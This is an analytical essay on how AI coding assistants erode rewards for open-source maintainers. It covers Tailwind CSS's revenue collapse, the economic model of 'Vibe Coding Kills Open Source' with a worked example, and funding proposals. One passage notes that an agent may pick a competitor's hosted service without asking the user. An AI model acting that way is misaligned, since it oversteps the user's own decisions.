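The maintainer has five hours a week, which is too little for the first option but enough for the other two. Closing the library to outsiders saves the most time but ends recruitment through pull requests. Requiring an issue keeps two of the three promising newcomers, who get to talk to the maintainer before writing any code. This option depends on whether the maintainer can recognize a poor idea in five minutes, which is harder if an AI wrote a long, plausible issue.

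Automated tests can also save maintainers time without keeping anyone out. Anyone can open a pull request to curl, but Chiang reports that pull requests haven't been a problem there, because no human looks at one until it has passed about 200 automatic checks. The checks don't show whether anyone wants the feature, though, and a small library is unlikely to have so many.

A maintainer who closes a project's pull requests notices the saved hours in the first week, but might not notice the lost recruits for years. Volunteers usually need two to three years to gain repository access, so a project that closed its pull requests in early 2026 might first notice the shortage in 2028 or 2029. The loss matters less at tldraw, where a company pays the main developers and can hire more. It matters much more for a volunteer project whose only maintainer is already tired, which also has the strongest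 reason to close its pull requests.

Some projects also cite security as a reason for closing to outside contributions, but Chiang disputes this reasoning. In two recent attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious code came from accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang would rather have outsiders help review code, write tests that reproduce bugs and describe problems clearly, and have projects recognize this as contributing. That could save maintainers time and help newcomers learn. But beginners can't judge difficult changes, and someone has to check their reviews at first.

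## What maintainers gain when users no longer visit

Few maintainers charge for their software. Most of what they get back depends on people noticing who made it, whether or not the project takes outside contributions. If more of a project's users work through an AI assistant, the project can grow while its maintainers get less out of it.

### How attention repays a maintainer

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways maintainers benefit from their projects. Downloads and GitHub stars build a reputation that can lead to a job. Companies that find a project through its documentation may hire the maintainer as a consultant. Some maintainers also sell something alongside the free code, such as a hosted version or extra features for businesses. Most of these benefits start when someone reads the documentation, opens an issue or asks a question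 in public.

In *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage* (FT Weekend Magazine, July 2026), Learner describes releasing a free tool that shows where water flows down a river, a few months before a job interview at the Financial Times. Learner credits the tool with the job, and it has had more views than all of Learner's stories for the paper combined. Rich Harris, who created the web framework Svelte, has worked on it as an employee of the cloud company Vercel since 2021.

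Most projects get no such attention. Koren and colleagues counted about 125 million GitHub repositories, of which only 10.32 million, or 8 percent, had ever received a star.

A reputation also depends on people believing that the developer did the work. AI makes it much easier to fill a CV with contributions, so employers will presumably give them less weight, even when the developer did the work.

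### Tailwind CSS: more downloads and less income

Tailwind CSS is a free framework for styling web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, pays for the work by selling related products, including ready-made page components. Its chief executive, Adam Wathan, says people find out about these products only through the documentation.

In January 2026 Wathan wrote that traffic to Tailwind's documentation was down about 40 percent from early 2023 and revenue was "down close to 80%," even though Tailwind was growing faster than ever (reprinted in Willison, 2026). Koren and colleagues show the same pattern in public data, with Tailwind's weekly downloads rising while Stack Overflow questions about it declined.

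PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* reports that the company laid off three of its four engineers on January 6. Wathan disclosed this while rejecting a pull request that would have added a version of the documentation for language models. With that version, even fewer people might have visited the pages where the company advertises. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained.

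The lost visits explain only part of the lost revenue. If visitors had kept buying at the same rate, a 40 percent drop in traffic would have reduced sales by about 40 percent. Assuming the declines in traffic and revenue are measured from about the same date, each visit now brings in only a third as much revenue as before. AI assistants can write page components, so some visitors probably no longer need to buy them. Tailwind also sold its products as one-time purchases, so it constantly needed new customers. A company with subscribers would have lost income more slowly.

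Things seem to have improved since. Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, the description of a podcast interview with Wathan, credits an earlier, candid podcast episode with "accidentally" having "turned everything around." It gives no revenue or staff numbers, so the size of the recovery is unclear. If the description is right, a burst of publicity helped the business after years of rising downloads had not.

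Customers who build their own tools could also threaten other projects that sell add-ons. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, cite a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, in which 32 percent said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey didn't measure how much those purchases would have cost. Purchased software's share of US investment has meanwhile grown, so any broad shift away from buying software doesn't show in the national figures.

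### The model in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI what you want, often without reading the code or knowing which packages (reusable pieces of software) it uses. Koren and colleagues ask what happens to open source if most people use packages this way. They adapted models of international trade, in which firms of different quality compete for customers. The model works in five steps:

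1. A developer builds a package before knowing how good it will be. Most packages turn out mediocre and a few turn out excellent.
2. The developer then decides whether to share it. Sharing takes further work on packaging, documentation and upkeep, so it is worthwhile only if the reward covers that cost. The reward is the number of users multiplied by a reward per user, which stands for reputation, job offers and income together.
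3. Users choose among the shared packages. Better packages attract more users, and a wider choice helps everyone find a closer match.
4. Developers use packages too, so a larger and better supply makes the next project cheaper to build.
5. People keep starting projects until the expected reward only just covers the cost of building one.

Once users have chosen a package, a share v of them use it through an AI assistant and the rest use it directly. Having both options makes every package more useful by a factor of (1 − v)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how readily people switch between them. But in what Koren and colleagues call the traditional business model, maintainers get nothing from people who work through AI, so the reward per user falls to (1 − v) times its old level.

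In the short run, only developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects. Building software gets easier while the reward stays the same, so people start more projects. The number of shared projects doesn't change, because the extra projects compete for the same users and only the better ones are worth sharing. So more projects go unreleased, which Koren and colleagues connect with AI slop. In the long run, users switch to AI as well and the reward falls.

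### A worked example

Suppose 70 percent of users work through AI. The other values are ones that Koren and colleagues prefer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | Share of users who work through AI | 0.7 | Chosen as an illustration |
| θ | How readily users switch between direct and AI use | 3 | Experiments with AI coding assistants |
| σ | How readily users switch between packages | 1.5 | A study of video games |
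| β | Weight of existing software in making new software | 1/3 | Studies of production in the technology sector |
| γ | How rare outstanding projects are (higher means rarer) | 3 | The distribution of GitHub stars, given σ |

In the long run, the number of projects started is multiplied by (1 − v) raised to the power 1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η, where η = 1 − β/γ. Here 1 − v is 0.3, η is 8/9 and 1/σ − 1/θ is 1/3, so the power is 1.125. Since 0.3^1.125 is 0.258, the number falls by 74 percent. The other results come from similar formulas.

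| Compared with no AI | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Projects shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared projects | +5% | −5% |
| User welfare | +5% | −36% |

In step 5, the number of projects started is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of building. The reward falls to 30 percent of its old level. The cost rises by 16 percent because the developer has far fewer packages to build on, even though AI makes each one 49 percent more useful. Dividing 0.30 by 1.16 gives 0.26, which is a drop of 74 percent.

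The 70 percent fall in shared projects is almost an assumption, because its formula, 1 − v, restates the premise that 70 percent of users stop giving anything back.

Average quality falls by only 5 percent, but fewer new projects mean fewer chances at an excellent one, so the number of projects above any high standard also falls by 74 percent. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* includes a question that expresses this worry: "If the maintainers of small projects give up, who will produce the next Linux?"

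### How far rewards can fall

AI also makes building cheaper, so the reward per user can fall somewhat without reducing the number of new projects. In the example, AI cuts the cost of building by about 12 percent at first, and the reward can fall by about 11 percent before people start fewer projects. Under the traditional business model, the reward falls by 70 percent.

Koren and colleagues describe two ways to stay within that limit. People who work through AI could give back at least 84 percent as much as direct users do. Or at least 84 percent of maintainers' rewards could come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company contracts.

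The limit for users is much looser, though the paper doesn't calculate it. With the same formulas and values, the reward per user could fall by 45 percent before users were worse off than without AI, because better tools make up for having fewer packages. At that limit, people working through AI would have to give back only about 35 percent as much as direct users do. Between the two limits, there would be fewer new projects than today, but users would still be better off than without AI. This matters because the paper's title is about open source dying, whereas most users probably care more about whether their software still works.

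### Do the assumptions hold?

People who work through AI can still give something back to a project. Miguel de Icaza gets detailed pull requests from SwiftTerm's users because they have AI, and an AI user's employer may pay for a hosted version or a support contract. But AI can also replace public contact, as the fall in Stack Overflow posts after ChatGPT's release shows. The site received only 986 new questions in September 2026, according to Malo and colleagues.

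The model also assumes a fixed number of users, although AI lets many people build software who couldn't before. If AI doubled the number of users and 70 percent of them worked through AI, there would be 60 direct users for every 100 before. The total reward would then fall by 40 percent, about as much as Tailwind's documentation traffic fell. With the other values unchanged, people would start 39 percent fewer projects, and the average user would be about 7 percent better off. The doubling is hypothetical, but without it the model predicts a large loss for users.

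Each project in the model has one developer, though Koren and colleagues write that larger teams would soften the losses only marginally. A bigger problem for open-source communities is that nobody in the model recruits a successor, answers a newcomer or reviews a stranger's code. The model therefore can't show an established project losing its future maintainers, and may be too optimistic in that respect.

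In the model, AI doesn't change the cost of sharing a project, which includes upkeep. But Ben Balter's agents took over most of the chores on a WordPress plugin, and he reports a similar change on other projects. Halving the cost in the model would double the number of shared projects, other things equal, and a 70 percent cut would cancel the 70 percent fall in reward. However, some maintainers spend more time dealing with AI slop, so the cost could rise or fall.

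There are no direct estimates of σ for open-source packages, so Koren and colleagues borrowed a value from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles between 1994 and 2002. They expect packages to be harder to swap than games, which would make the loss to users larger. But a coding agent can rewrite a program to use a different library in minutes, which makes packages easier to swap. If σ were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the number of projects started would still fall by 71 percent, but user welfare would fall by only 9 percent instead of 36.

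Many maintainers would write software without any of these rewards, because they need it or enjoy it. Like a grant, enjoyment that doesn't depend on users continues however people use the software. For a hobbyist who gets nearly all the reward that way, the 84 percent requirement is easy to meet. But some enjoyment depends on users. The maintainers at EuroPython said they wanted to see the person on the other side, and Koren asked Learner why a developer who wants to be popular among people should "write something that is only used by machines."

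### Downloads without engagement

The January 2026 version of the paper relies on theory, published estimates and the Tailwind case. Learner describes experiments the team has since run with six coding models. Downloads increased greatly for packages that the models often recommended, but this didn't lead to the kind of engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This result matches what the paper's theoretical model assumes, and it is better evidence than the Tailwind case.

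Learner doesn't report how large the increases were, how the team measured engagement, or whether it compared these packages with similar ones that the models rarely recommended. That comparison matters because models tend to recommend packages that are already popular, which might have grown anyway. Download counts also include automated installs. An agent that reinstalls a package every time it tests a program adds downloads without adding a user, so engagement per download would fall even if people behaved as before.

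There are no signs yet of the predicted long-run decline in new projects. Malo and colleagues find that public software creation rose sharply around early 2025, and they cite research by Demirer and colleagues that found more new applications on software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use. This resembles the short-run prediction, in which people start more projects and release a smaller share of them. It is also consistent with the long-run prediction, which is hard to disprove for now because the paper gives no date for when the decline should begin. A steady fall in newly shared packages would support the long-run prediction, while several more years of growth, with most users working through AI, would be strong evidence against it.

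### Is open source a business?

Chad Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry at the time, accepts that businesses like Tailwind's are in trouble but rejects the paper's title. In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Whitacre (2026) argues that open source is a way for a community to develop software and that selling add-ons is one way to subsidize it, so a business that loses its customers can fail without open source failing too.

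Whitacre's main example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run themselves. Peter Steinberger vibe-coded it, and within three months it was the 14th-most popular project on GitHub. Steinberger is putting it into a foundation instead of selling it. Whitacre adds that AI lets competent developers make contributions they otherwise wouldn't have had time for.

OpenClaw shows that a vibe-coded project can attract enormous attention, but it is a weak test of Koren and colleagues' model. Attention in open source has always gone to a few big hits, so one more is little evidence about the thousands of ordinary packages. OpenClaw is also a program that people choose and talk about, whereas an agent installs a date-parsing library on their behalf. Koren and colleagues concede that their model doesn't distinguish visible applications from hidden infrastructure. I expect the hidden packages to lose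 the most contact with users, and those are often the ones that everything else depends on.

Whitacre calls open source a gift community. Glyph Lefkowitz, a longtime Python developer, disagrees with the idea of a simple one-way gift. *Who Is Open Source About?* (Lefkowitz, 2026) describes open source as a web of ongoing relationships in which maintainers and users owe each other something, even if nobody has written it down. On that view, an AI that hides which packages it uses harms even a maintainer who never wanted money, because the user doesn't know there is a relationship to keep up.

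### What open source offers besides code

If an agent can copy a project in a week, a company might question whether to publish its code. The scheduling company Cal.com closed its source in April 2026. In February, tldraw's developers had discussed making their tests private so that nobody could use them to rebuild the product with an agent. Steve Ruiz, the creator of tldraw, later said this was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public.

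Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, argues that open-source code was always free to copy, so its value must have come from elsewhere. The sources of value Bleasel lists are the trust that comes from being able to read the code, the ability to fix it yourself, the community, a hosted version, and the maintainers' years of experience with the problem.

AI probably makes reading and fixing code easier, since users who can't program can now ask an agent to do it. A hosted version still saves people the trouble of running the software, though an agent may choose a competitor's version without asking the user. Community and experience are more at risk, because users who don't know the maintainers exist can't value their expertise.

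Companies that sell open-source software seem fairly content with AI. Linux Foundation research, linked from Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), found that 72 percent of commercial open-source companies report a net positive effect from AI, and that they rank brand and trust above code. That figure leaves out companies that had already failed, and firms with sales staff and contracts depend less on documentation visits than Tailwind did. Because a brand also depends on attention, these companies may be relying partly on a reputation they built when developers still chose their own packages.

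### Other ways to pay maintainers

In Koren and colleagues' model, the market produces too little open source even without AI, because maintainers receive only a fraction of the value they create. Koren and colleagues estimate that development costs equal about 0.1 percent of what users gain. They don't want to slow AI down, and instead propose three ways to bring money back to maintainers.

One proposal is a "Spotify" model, in which AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to use. Coding tools already have data on which packages they install, so collecting audited data would be cheap. Developers are also already paying for AI tools, and Harris told Learner that spending $100 or $200 a month on them to write software has become normal.

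Sharing subscription revenue among packages would mostly benefit the widely used ones. Suppose an AI company set aside $5 a month per subscriber and divided it equally among the packages each subscriber's software uses. The Financial Times app uses more than 2,000 packages. If each subscriber's software used 2,000, each package would get a quarter of a cent per subscriber. A package that a million subscribers used would earn $2,500 a month, a significant sum for a volunteer. The library that Ines uses to read water gauges, with perhaps 300 users, would earn 75 cents.

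Paying by use would also reward people for inflating use. Someone could publish hundreds of tiny packages, or publish one and have agents install it over and over. curl and ESLint both gave up far smaller payment schemes, and a scheme covering every package on the internet would need much better checks than either project had.

Whitacre proposed something similar a couple of years earlier, a line for open source on cloud providers' invoices, and talked to some of the companies that might have adopted it. Those conversations showed how much "coordination and will" it would take. Whitacre also points out that musicians aren't fond of Spotify, and quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that voluntary payments can ever reach a level people accept as enough.

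The second proposal is direct funding from foundations, companies and governments, which doesn't depend on anyone visiting the documentation. A 2024 survey that Koren and colleagues cite estimates that organizations already contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. These contributions go where employers need them. Authors from ACM, a professional society for computing, warn that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep (reported in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

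Whitacre points to the Open Source Pledge and the Open Source Endowment, and is involved in both. They rely on companies and donors who want to be seen paying. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund uses public money, which Whitacre counts as a form of taxation. Grants suit a small but important library better than payment by use, because a funder can decide that software for river authorities matters even if few people install it. But someone has to notice the library first, and the maintainer has to find time to apply.

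The third proposal is to sell things that don't depend on documentation visits, such as licenses for large companies or paid access to a service. Koren and colleagues expect that, as long as people working through AI contribute nothing, this will slow the decline but not prevent it. It is also the least likely to help small projects, because a volunteer who maintains a library has no sales team and usually nothing a large company would pay for.
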